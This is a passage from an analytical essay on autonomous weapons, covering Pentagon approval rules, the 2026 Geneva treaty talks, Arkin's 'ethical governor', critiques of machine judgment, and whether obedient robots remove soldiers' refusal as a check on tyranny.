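The drone then needs a second approval before the army can field it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research. The approval covers a particular set of uses. The drone has to go through both rounds again if a substantial change in its algorithms, its intended missions, surroundings or targets, or the enemy's expected countermeasures puts it outside what the officials approved.

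This is close to what Wood's argument requires, because it ties approval to tasks and conditions. But the directive doesn't define "sufficient confidence" numerically, so two officials could look at the same 300 clean trials and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking the rules. The directive leaves the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

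Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior approvals. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. Autonomous weapons that a person supervises are exempt if they target objects, not people, and are used to defend drones, or to defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment are also exempt.

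The exemption for defensive weapons would probably cover many uses of Aegis and Patriot. The reason for it is that a crew facing a missile attack may have no alternative to automation. Exempt weapons still have to go through testing and a legal review. But defensive use didn't make these systems safe for friendly pilots, and the senior review might be a good time to ask why.

The Pentagon can also waive the directive's requirements. Congress now requires the secretary of defense to report any waiver to its defence committees within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. This gives Congress some check on waivers, but only after they are granted. Human Rights Watch considers the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. One weakness is that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive,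 because it is the department's own policy.

### The update that was due in September

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review of it every year after that. The update was still pending when Tan wrote about it in late July, and news and web searches found no published version after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued the update without publishing it, so outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, has changed.

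The memorandum indicates what the update should aim for. Besides setting terms for AI companies, it requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Of the four requirements, this is the closest to fidelity to intent. Robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, which the 3/n bound can never establish. Officials also had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. These methods could matter more than the directive's wording if they quantify "sufficient confidence".

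Outside experts want the update to settle what the directive covers. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under that definition, some targeting software might need the same senior approval as a drone. This would close a gap, because bad data or a bad recommendation can send an accurate missile to a school. It would also make the review much bigger, since targeting software changes often and many people use it for different purposes.

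The Pentagon is trying to field weapons faster. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt, an office to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare and try out a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A Senate bill would give authority over operational testing to a similar command. Soldiers who help test a weapon early can catch confusing displays and unrealistic assumptions, but a command whose success depends on fielding drones would also judge whether they are ready.

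A memorandum on faster approval of counter-drone weapons tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to reuse earlier test data for comparable decisions, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) Reusing data makes sense if the weapon and the conditions are the same. Officials who refuse a request must document their reasons and send them to a central task force, but the published summary mentions no such duty for those who approve one. That could push officials towards approval, as it would a supervisor who has to justify every rejected target.

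### Legal reviews and unpredictable weapons

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires member states to determine, before they use a new weapon, whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review whenever the Pentagon intends to acquire or modify an autonomous weapon.

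Lawyers reviewing a weapon depend on its testers, because they can't judge whether users can direct it at a military objective without knowing how often it hits something else, and under what conditions. For counter-drone weapons, the Pentagon now wants lawyers to finish their reviews within about ten days of receiving the necessary information. That may be enough time to read a good test report, but not to notice what the testers left out. States also review their own weapons and seldom publish the results, so outsiders can't compare standards.

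The ICRC has urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) by Anews, a Turkish news site. According to the article, the ICRC is concerned that when a weapon's effects are hard to predict and limit, it is harder to obey the rules that protect civilians. The article contrasts such weapons with a bullet, which follows a predictable path.

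"Unpredictable" can mean two things. Testers may know that a weapon fails once in 10,000 attacks but not which attack will fail. Ordinary shells are unpredictable in this sense, and armies use them lawfully. Alternatively, nobody may know the failure rate, because the tests were too few or the conditions have changed. A ban makes much more sense for weapons of the second kind, since their users can't tell how much risk they are imposing on civilians. But the ban would need a standard of evidence for predictability, and a government that keeps its test results secret could call any of its weapons predictable.

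### Who answers for a mistake?

Even a thoroughly tested weapon will sometimes kill the wrong person. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in his 2007 article *Killer Robots* that nobody could fairly be blamed for such a death if the weapon learned and decided for itself to such an extent that people couldn't predict what it would do. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrong targets. The commander didn't choose the target and couldn't control the choice. Punishing the machine is pointless, because it can't suffer. Philosophers call this lack of anyone to blame the responsibility gap. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

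One reply is that armies already divide responsibility among many people. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that the chain of command can also divide responsibility for autonomous weapons among the people who build them, approve them and order their use. A Pentagon official similarly told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

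In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think Sparrow should have asked whether the weapon distributes risk fairly among soldiers and civilians. They think governments have a duty to regulate its design so that it does. Similarly, if a bridge built to a proper standard collapses in a freak storm, there may be nobody to blame, but people accept that this alone doesn't make it wrong to build bridges.

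Testing affects how convincing these replies are. A commander who uses a weapon with a known failure rate of one in 10,000 has accepted a definite risk and can be asked to defend that choice, while one who uses an untested weapon has accepted an unknown risk, which is easier to condemn. Blame is harder to assign when superiors have wrongly assured the commander that the tests were adequate. It should then fall on the people who approved the weapon, who are fairly easy to identify because Directive 3000.09 specifies which officials must sign.

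None of this guarantees that anyone will be punished. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an operator who makes an honest mistake with a well-tested weapon may have committed no crime. The same can happen with other weapons. American investigators found no negligence when a Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado in 2003. Sparrow's argument is strongest against weapons that behave in ways nobody could foresee. It is weaker against a drone that matches objects to a target profile, because its makers and users can foresee the kinds of mistake it will make, even if not each individual mistake.

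### Geneva, November 2026

The effort to turn such principles into treaty law reached a deadline in November 2026, when the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their seventh review conference. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. The conference ended on 21 November with governments agreeing to spend two more years working on an "instrument". A group of experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding.

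Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations on rules to limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). They wanted a treaty within a year, according to the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian. Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), while the Guardian's figure was over 100. In October, 163 states had made a looser commitment by backing a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiating an instrument.

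The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision. Russia led the opposition and stalled from the first day, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report that also draws on the Guardian. Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. Diplomats said Russia was not acting in good faith.

The United States also opposed a binding text, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. But diplomats told the Guardian that the American delegates, unlike the Russians, were looking for wording that everyone could accept. Washington had suggested taking five years. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected that, pointing out that states can conclude a treaty in 15 months. In September, RBC-Ukraine had reported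 that the American and Russian delegations removed a UN draft's requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

The other military powers took mixed positions. Antena 3 reports that Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea opposed new binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement. It also reports that European and NATO countries, along with Ukraine, China and Iran, supported a new protocol or were open to one. Some governments may have been willing to discuss a protocol without wanting it to bind them.

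Existing humanitarian law doesn't specify how long an autonomous weapon may stay active, how large an area it may search or how much testing it needs. New rules could set such limits. Supporters of new rules argue that these weapons raise problems that existing law doesn't settle, while opponents have argued that existing law is enough. Inspectors would have trouble checking the limits, because they are mostly software settings. The rules could still influence what armies buy and give investigators a standard to apply after an attack.

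Delegates at the conference replaced "negotiate" with "develop" because some governments objected to the stronger word. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding agreement remained possible. Campaigners called the mandate "watered-down". Governments that lose patience could write a treaty elsewhere, as other governments did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States couldn't block such a treaty, but it wouldn't bind them unless they joined, and neither has joined the ban on cluster munitions.

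## Could machines keep to humanitarian rules better than soldiers do?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons could eventually break the law of war less often than soldiers do, and that this would save civilian lives. He doesn't believe that a machine will ever behave perfectly in battle. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons usually assume that the weapons will put civilians in more danger than soldiers do.

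### Arkin's argument

Arkin's case rests largely on the claim that a robot doesn't need to defend itself. A soldier at a checkpoint may have seconds to decide whether an approaching car carries a bomb or a family. Waiting could be fatal, so some soldiers shoot. A robot could wait, because an army can replace it. Arkin thinks designers must rank civilian lives above the robot's survival, though he admits that nothing guarantees they will.

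This addresses a real cause of civilian deaths. As the insurgency grew in Iraq, US forces harmed civilians mainly in shootings at checkpoints and around convoys, according to CNA. But the argument works only if the robot has only itself to protect. If twenty soldiers are asleep behind the checkpoint, letting the car come closer puts them at risk.

A robot also has no fear, anger or desire for revenge. Investigators thought the Vincennes crew had misread information because they expected an attack, and Arkin adds that a robot could avoid this kind of mistake. This is less convincing, because designers can build their own expectations into software, as they did with the broad criteria that led Patriot to misclassify the Tornado.

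He also expects robots to have better sensors than soldiers and to combine information from more sources. Designers could program them to hold fire when a target's identification is uncertain, and to record and report violations by the soldiers around them.

### What soldiers told the Army

For evidence of how soldiers behave, Arkin relies on an anonymous mental health survey that the US Army conducted in Iraq in 2006. It covered 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines and was the first in its series to include questions about battlefield ethics.

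Human Rights First's *Statement on U.S. Military Mental Health Report* says that only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of Marines surveyed agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect. In each group, 17 percent wanted to treat all non-combatants as insurgents. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that 41 percent of soldiers and 44 percent of Marines would allow torture to save a comrade's life. About 10 percent admitted to abusing non-combatants or damaging property unnecessarily. Fewer than half of the soldiers would report a unit member for unethical conduct.

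The Army repeated the survey in 2007 and found that reports of unethical behaviour had barely changed, even though soldiers rated their ethics training more highly. The results, published in the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V Operation Iraqi Freedom 06-08* (2008), also suggest why some soldiers behaved badly. Reports of insulting or hitting civilians and damaging their property became more common over the first nine or ten months of a deployment, then declined. Combat experience statistically accounted for the rise. For insults, these experiences included coming under fire, handling human remains and facing threats that the rules of engagement barred soldiers from responding to. Soldiers with mental health problems were also more likely to report misconduct.

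These findings support Arkin's view that strain makes people behave worse, and machines don't experience strain. But the surveys didn't measure unlawful killing. The 10 percent figure combines violence against people with damage to property, and many soldiers who rejected the statement about dignity may never have harmed anyone.

Cruelty also doesn't seem to be the main reason armies kill civilians. CNA found that in Afghanistan, misidentification and collateral damage from attacks on real targets caused civilian casualties about equally often. Using machines that feel no anger or fear would do little to reduce collateral damage, though the absence of fear might prevent some misidentifications if the machines could recognise civilians at least as well as soldiers can.

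### The ethical governor

Arkin and his students designed a program, the "ethical governor", to block unlawful attacks. The name comes from the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the controls that release the weapon, and it works in four steps:

1. It converts sensor data, maps and mission orders into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone". It treats a target as identified only if the certainty λ reaches a threshold τ that people set before the mission.
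2. It checks the prohibitions, which come from the law of war and the rules of engagement. If any one of them applies, it blocks the attack.
3. It checks the obligations, which are orders to attack certain kinds of target, such as enemy convoys. If none applies, it blocks the attack. A target that the drone may lawfully attack is therefore not enough; somebody must also have ordered attacks of that kind.
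4. It estimates the collateral damage D for different weapons and release points, and compares it with a limit that depends on the target's military necessity, m. If every option exceeds the limit, it blocks the attack.

The governor therefore permits an attack only if λ ≥ τ, no prohibition applies, at least one obligation applies and D ≤ D_max(m). Necessity, m, runs from 1 to 5. The governor allows no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. When it blocks an attack, it notifies the operator and the planning software, which can look for another way.

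In one simulated mission, a drone finds an enemy convoy in its kill zone. A hospital is close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The targeting software proposes an attack. Attacking the convoy violates no prohibition, and the drone has orders to attack convoys. The governor selects a 500-pound bomb and rejects any release point from which the blast would damage the hospital or the apartments. It finds one that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The target's military necessity allows limited collateral damage, so the governor permits the attack.

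The taxi example shows how much can depend on a programming choice. The governor starts with the most effective weapon and tries a weaker one only if the collateral damage is too high. In the simulation's invented figures, the bomb had a 90 percent chance of success against a convoy and endangered civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile had only a 20 percent chance but endangered civilians within 20 feet. The drone carried four Hellfires. If each shot were independent, firing all four would have had a 59 percent chance of success (1 − 0.8⁴), and the taxi's passengers might have lived. The governor did not evaluate this option because the bomb was already within the limit. The program's search order therefore settled whether to accept a lower chance of success to save the passengers, which is a question for a commander and a lawyer.

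In another mission, the drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because its rules prohibited attacks near cultural landmarks. American officers similarly held fire in 2006 on a large group of suspected Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan. The rule is easy to program and test, but it is stricter than the law, which doesn't make fighters immune just because they are in a cemetery. An enemy who knew of the rule could exploit it by meeting in cemeteries.

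Arkin's team built a prototype of the governor and ran it only in simulation. The simulated drone attacked every enemy it identified unless the governor intervened, so the missions tested whether the rules would block an attack. The simulation supplied the information about who was a soldier and who was a mourner, so the missions didn't test whether a real camera could tell them apart.

The US Army Research Office funded the work, but Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Pentagon would use the system. No armed force is publicly known to have fielded such a system since. Weng (2017), introducing a later interview with Arkin, still listed how to represent knowledge in ethical robots as an open question. Armies do use parts of the idea, such as no-strike lists and software that estimates collateral damage, but mostly to help people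 decide.

### Can the governor see a civilian?

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, objects that the governor depends on information no sensor can supply. A camera may distinguish a person from a car, but civilian status isn't visible. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians largely as people who are not members of armed forces. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities and regain it when they stop. An image may not show whether a man with a rifle is fighting or guarding his sheep, or whether a man with a phone is directing mortar fire.

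Arkin concedes that accurate identification is a major assumption of his research, but he expects better sensors to make it possible eventually. Until then, the governor can hold fire when the certainty of an identification is below its threshold, or the drone can move closer for a better look. He has also proposed starting with narrow missions, and has supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they can meet his standard, though not a permanent ban.

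The threshold protects civilians only if the certainty score is accurate. If τ is 0.95 and the software reports a certainty of 0.99 for every man carrying a long object, even a governor with flawless logic will allow all those attacks. If only 80 percent of those men are fighters, one attack in five will be on a civilian. Learned image recognition is often overconfident like this in unfamiliar scenes, which adds to the false alarms that occur when there are few real targets among many civilians.

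Image recognition has improved greatly since Arkin built the prototype, so some of Sharkey's doubts about vision are out of date. His point about legal status still largely holds. The models that Vals AI tested in 2026 marked ambulances and medics as targets, although these are easier to recognise than a civilian without a uniform or emblem.

### Can it weigh a life against a convoy?

Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim point that will do the least collateral damage in a given attack. Software can help with this, as the governor did by steering the blast away from the hospital. The hard problem is deciding whether the attack's military advantage justifies the civilian deaths that remain. The law doesn't specify how many deaths a given advantage justifies, and lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would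 have decided with the information available.

The governor doesn't have to solve the hard problem, because a person assigns the level of military necessity beforehand and its designers define "low" and "high" damage. This is reasonable if the facts stay the same. But if the convoy was carrying ammunition to a battle that ended an hour ago, destroying it may no longer be worth anybody's life, and the governor will still apply the old level. An operator could send a new level to a drone with a radio link, but not to one that flies alone, which is the kind armies want most.

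Arkin can reply that soldiers are no better at this calculation and often have less time for it. But a commander can be asked to explain a decision and may change it when the reasons no longer apply. The governor can report which rule allowed an attack, which is useful in an inquiry, but its table doesn't explain why three civilian deaths would be acceptable and four would not.

Even a weapon that followed every rule might harm more civilians than a careful soldier would. CNA compares this to a 2015 study in which self-driving cars were five times as likely as conventional cars to be in a crash, although none of the crashes was their fault. They followed the traffic rules but didn't anticipate other drivers' mistakes. Self-driving cars have since become much safer, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, now reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. But its engineers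 had millions of miles of ordinary traffic to learn from, and no enemy was trying to fool the cars.

### Does a machine without rage also lack mercy?

In its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, Human Rights Watch argued that removing emotions would also remove one of the best safeguards civilians have. In its example, two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. A soldier could recognise her fear and understand the game. A machine might detect two armed people and a third running towards it. (The report also warned that machines, unlike soldiers, would never refuse to fire on their own people.)

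The soldier in this example has to recognise what is happening before feeling compassion, so better software could in principle fix part of the problem. Recognition and compassion also both mattered in an attack in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010. A drone crew followed three vehicles for hours, believing they were about to attack American troops. Image analysts told the crew that there were children in the group, but this information didn't reach the ground force that made the decision. Helicopters fired on the vehicles and stopped when their pilots saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear. CNA counts 23 civilian casualties.

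A system that combined all the reports, as Arkin wants, might have prevented that attack. Once it had begun, however, the pilots stopped it because colourful clothing made them uneasy, though no rule had told them to look for it.

Arkin has tried to replace some of what emotions do. Another part of his design, the "ethical adaptor", contains a number he calls guilt. If an attack causes more harm than the governor predicted, the number rises, and past certain levels the robot loses the use of its more destructive weapons. This could limit the repeated mistakes that worried Scharre, but only after somebody has been hurt. The governor also reclassifies an enemy who has surrendered or been wounded as a non-combatant and calls for soldiers to take him prisoner. Designers can therefore encode the mercy that the law requires, as long as the sensors recognise a surrender.

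Machines would have more trouble with mercy that the law doesn't require. George Orwell wrote that in the Spanish Civil War he didn't shoot an enemy soldier who was running away holding up his trousers. The man was a lawful target, and Orwell's commander might well have wanted him dead. Such acts make soldiers less faithful to their orders, and nobody counts them, so we can't say whether they save more people than soldiers kill in rage.

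### A shell that looks first

A more ambitious proposal is to require AI in some weapons. Kramer reports that unnamed experts consider such weapons safer because they can make a decision, even an imperfect one, before striking. An ordinary artillery shell or unguided bomb hits whatever is where it lands.

The argument is persuasive for software that can only cancel an attack. If an army fired 100 shells at places where enemy trucks had recently stopped, and civilians had since arrived at ten of them, ordinary shells would hit all ten. If each shell had a camera that detected civilians 80 percent of the time and could divert the shell to empty ground, the shells would hit only two of the ten. Even mediocre recognition can help, because a mistake either leaves the attack as it was or spares a truck. But if the shell can also choose a new target, it could attack a bus that an ordinary shell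 would not have come near.

The 2008 ban on cluster munitions already exempts weapons of roughly this kind. To qualify, a weapon must have fewer than ten submunitions, and each must weigh more than four kilograms, be able to detect and attack a single target object, and have electronic devices to destroy or deactivate itself. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell, for example, releases two submunitions that scan the ground for armoured vehicles and self-destruct if they find none. The treaty permits such weapons but does not require them, and their sensors are designed to detect armoured vehicles, not people nearby.

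A requirement would therefore have to specify what the AI must look for. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had AI, but it seems to have been trained to recognise propane tanks. An enemy could also protect real trucks by surrounding them with mannequins, which would give armies a reason to switch off the cancelling.

Greater precision can also make commanders less careful. If the army in the example trusted its new shells enough to fire 500 of them under the same conditions, it would again hit civilians in ten places. CNA describes a similar effect in Afghanistan, where the apparent precision of remotely piloted drones lulled forces into using inadequate targeting procedures.

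Humanitarian law might even require armies to use such shells in some circumstances, by the reasoning CNA applies to autonomous weapons that put civilians at less risk. But the law requires only feasible precautions. An army can't use shells it doesn't have, and the duty is usually understood not to include buying the best equipment available.

### Better than whom?

Much of this disagreement comes from comparing machines with different things. Human Rights Watch compares them with a soldier who notices the mother's fear and has the nerve to wait. Current machines would do worse than that soldier at almost everything except tasks like missile defence, where people are too slow. Arkin compares his robot with the soldiers in the 2006 survey, who are tired, frightened and sometimes vengeful. The case for compulsory AI uses a much lower standard, the unguided shell, which has no judgment at all.

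The soldiers against whom machines are judged can also improve. In Afghanistan after 2009, better guidance and training helped them protect civilians, with no apparent loss of effectiveness or rise in friendly casualties. An army that wants to spare civilians may therefore get results sooner by changing its procedures than by waiting for Arkin's robot.

The most useful comparison is between an autonomous weapon and whatever the army would otherwise have used for the same task. A drone that attacks one identified launcher may well be better for a village than an artillery barrage, but it would probably be worse than a patrol that could walk up to a house and ask who lived there.

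No published study appears to compare civilian harm with and without a system like the ethical governor, and one is hardly possible while no army is known to use such a system. The closest evidence comes from Afghanistan, where remotely piloted drones had a worse record on civilian harm than crewed aircraft. The drones' pilots were in no physical danger, so personal safety alone evidently didn't make them careful enough. But this is weak evidence against Arkin, because people still made the decisions, often to protect troops on the ground.

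If armies do collect figures, they could easily mislead. CNA recommends using autonomous weapons first where civilians are rare or easy to distinguish, such as underwater. That is sensible, but it would make the weapons look safer than they are. In this invented example, each side makes 1,000 attacks:

| Where | Soldiers' attacks that harm civilians | Machines' attacks that harm civilians |
|---|---|---|
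| Open country | 1 of 100 (1%) | 9 of 900 (1%) |
| Cities | 90 of 900 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Total | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) | 29 of 1,000 (2.9%) |

The machines' total is less than a third of the soldiers', even though the machines do no better than the soldiers in open country and twice as badly in cities.

An army could compare machines and soldiers more fairly, without firing any weapons, by running a governor on recordings of past missions, including those in which crews decided not to attack. Investigators could then compare the governor's decisions with the crews' and with what was later learned about the people on the ground. The recordings would show only what a crew had chosen to film, but investigators would at least be judging the machine and the soldiers on the same scenes.

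## Does a weapon that obeys do good or harm according to who controls it?

Arkin's ethical governor would enforce whatever rules its owners loaded into it. An army that wanted to spare civilians could require near certainty before each attack, and an army that wanted to empty a city could list every adult in it as a combatant. The governor would work equally well for both. This is why the instrument view holds that a reliable weapon adds no aims of its own, so whether it protects people or massacres them depends on who controls it.

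### A stretcher or a machine gun

The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended a general version of this view in his 2014 essay "Guns Don't Kill, People Kill". He argued that values belong to the people who make and use a tool, since nobody can find a value by examining the tool itself.

To apply the argument to autonomous weapons, suppose a hundred armed robots reliably stop people from crossing a line around a refugee camp. They protect the refugees if their orders are to keep a militia out, but imprison them if their orders are to let nobody leave. An equally reliable model would have the same effect in either case, so the orders seem to explain the whole difference. On this view, better reliability isn't a moral improvement in itself, since a more accurate drone might have killed more people at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

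Ukraine's ground robots show how easily one kind of machine can serve different purposes. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) reports figures from DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' combat system. The robots completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, with a total of about 112,000 by early September. The figures don't separate evacuations of wounded soldiers from deliveries of ammunition. They may also include combat missions, because UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* lists combat among August's tasks. One special operations unit said its robots had rescued 45 soldiers over the summer and delivered more than 41 tonnes of supplies, according to London Business News' *The machines taking the bullets*.

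Other ground robots carry weapons. The Ukrainian army claims that a remote-controlled robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days with no soldiers there (Kirichenko, *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, 2026). Developers treat the vehicles as universal carriers for radars, mortars or missiles, according to News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026). A Ukrainian company commander quoted in that article calls the robots "tools that support people" and wants humans to provide the judgment and take responsibility.

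But the same army uses both the stretcher and the machine gun, and people steer most of these robots. Control changed more clearly in Iraq. Haider al-Abadi, then prime minister, said in 2015 that his forces had lost 2,300 American-made Humvees when the Islamic State group took Mosul the year before. The vehicles worked just as well for the group, which turned some of them into car bombs.

### Soldiers who refuse

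The refugee camp example compares one reliable weapon with another. But replacing soldiers with robots may change the outcome even if the commander's aims stay the same, because soldiers sometimes refuse orders.

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, warned that states could use autonomous weapons to suppress demonstrations and terrorise their own populations (*Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, 2013). Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) adds that abusive governments might not have to fire the weapons. It quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that the threat of automated violence could keep tyrants in power, much as fear of the police and army already can.

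The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is a well-documented case of refusal. Hardline officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, resisted from the parliament building, with thousands of supporters outside. The plotters wanted the KGB's elite Alpha unit to storm the building, but Alpha's officers refused, and several senior army commanders also held back. The coup collapsed the next day. The officers may have feared being blamed for a bloodbath as much as they objected to one, but either way their refusal spared the people outside an assault.

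Other soldiers and police have carried out atrocities even when they could have refused. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning describes a German police battalion that received orders to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village, in July 1942. The battalion's commander offered to excuse older men who didn't feel up to it. About a dozen of the roughly 500 men accepted. Others dropped out later, but Browning estimates that at least 80 percent of the men assigned to shoot kept going until they had killed about 1,500 people.

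A refusal can also fail because the ruler finds someone else to carry out the order. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Group Army into Beijing against protesters. The authorities removed and later imprisoned him, and his army went in under other officers. Troops killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands.

Refusal is therefore an unreliable check, and it probably protects some people much better than others. The crowd in Moscow spoke the soldiers' language and might have included their relatives, while the victims at Józefów belonged to a minority that the German state had spent years dehumanising. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns, most of them against governments, and found that campaigns succeeded more often when security forces changed sides. This may be partly because soldiers abandon rulers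 who are already losing.

Even an unreliable check can influence a ruler who doesn't know whether it will work. A president who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the army will refuse to fire, and that a refusal would end the regime, has a strong reason to negotiate. Protesters who think the same have a reason to stay in the square. If everyone knows that autonomous weapons will fire, both reasons disappear. This seems to be the best argument for the check, and it doesn't depend on soldiers being especially humane.

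Human Rights Watch concedes that soldiers and police also violate rights, "sometimes egregiously", but argues that people can respect others' rights and machines can't. It also argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to distinguish peaceful protesters from violent ones, because both may wear masks and helmets. That would matter to a government trying to police a march lawfully, but not to a ruler who wants to disperse everyone.

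Removing soldiers' discretion has advantages too. Heyns points out that robots wouldn't rape, or torture anyone unless somebody had programmed them to, and repeats an observation that they don't stage coups. Myanmar's generals also refused to obey civilian leaders when the army overthrew an elected government in February 2021 and then shot people who protested. So replacing soldiers with obedient machines removes a danger as well as a safeguard. Which matters more depends on whether the ruler or the army is the greater threat to the country.

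So far this is mostly a forecast. The historical cases involve soldiers, and there is no public case of a government using autonomous weapons against a crowd because its troops had refused.

### When force becomes cheap

Low risk to the attacker can also change what a commander wants to do. Heyns argues that people avoid wars partly because they fear being killed, losing relatives or having to kill, and that autonomous weapons weaken all three fears. Voters might lose interest, which would make the decision to fight mainly a financial or diplomatic one.

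The 2011 air campaign in Libya, in which crewed jets flew many of the missions, suggests that low risk to a country's own forces can have a similar effect without autonomous weapons. American law generally requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress approves them. When the deadline passed, the Obama administration argued that the operation didn't count as "hostilities", partly because no American ground troops were fighting and American casualties were unlikely.

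Heyns notes that total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people. If autonomous weapons cut the deaths in an average war by 40 percent but made wars twice as common, total deaths would increase by 20 percent. Nobody has good estimates of either effect.

One objection is that the same reasoning would condemn precise bombs and anything else that protects an army's own soldiers. Heyns replies that reducing soldiers' risk is different from removing one side from danger altogether, which he thinks may turn war into one-sided killing. He also expects the people under attack to target the other country's civilians if they can't reach its soldiers. This reply works best for a rich state fighting a poor one. In Ukraine both armies have robots, and soldiers on both sides still die in large numbers.

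Low risk can also prevent a war from growing. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike that he had been told might kill 150 people, saying it would not have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If a pilot had died, he would have found it harder to hold back. Governments might also be more willing to stop a massacre abroad if they didn't have to risk their own troops. Force that carries little risk to a country's own troops probably makes small attacks more common, especially the targeted killings across borders that worry Heyns. Its effect on large wars is much less certain.

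### Armed groups

Cheap weapons also spread to more people. Anews reports that before the Geneva conference in November 2026, the UN human rights office warned that unless states prohibited autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal organisations could get them more and more easily.

Non-state armed groups adopted simpler drones years ago. In October 2016 a small Islamic State drone exploded in northern Iraq, killing two of the Kurdish fighters who had recovered it. In January 2018 thirteen improvised drones, probably launched by Syrian rebels, used satellite navigation to fly to two Russian bases in Syria. Neither attack used software to choose a target, but the second did not need pilots near the bases.

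A group can already program a drone to fly to a market and explode, so target selection would add less to these attacks than it might seem. It could make a bigger difference against moving targets, or against a particular kind of person or vehicle. The necessary parts are cheap, as Ukraine's last-mile guidance modules show, and small computers that can run image recognition are widely sold. Explosives and people who can assemble a working drone are harder to find.

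Good users of autonomous weapons need higher-quality technology than bad users do, which challenges the instrument view's suggestion that both gain equally from the same technology. An army that wants to hit military trucks and spare civilian ones needs very good recognition software and months of testing. A group that wants to kill anyone in a crowd can use software that merely detects people, because the software's mistakes don't matter to the group. Autonomous weapons may therefore become good enough for massacres well before they are good enough for careful soldiers.

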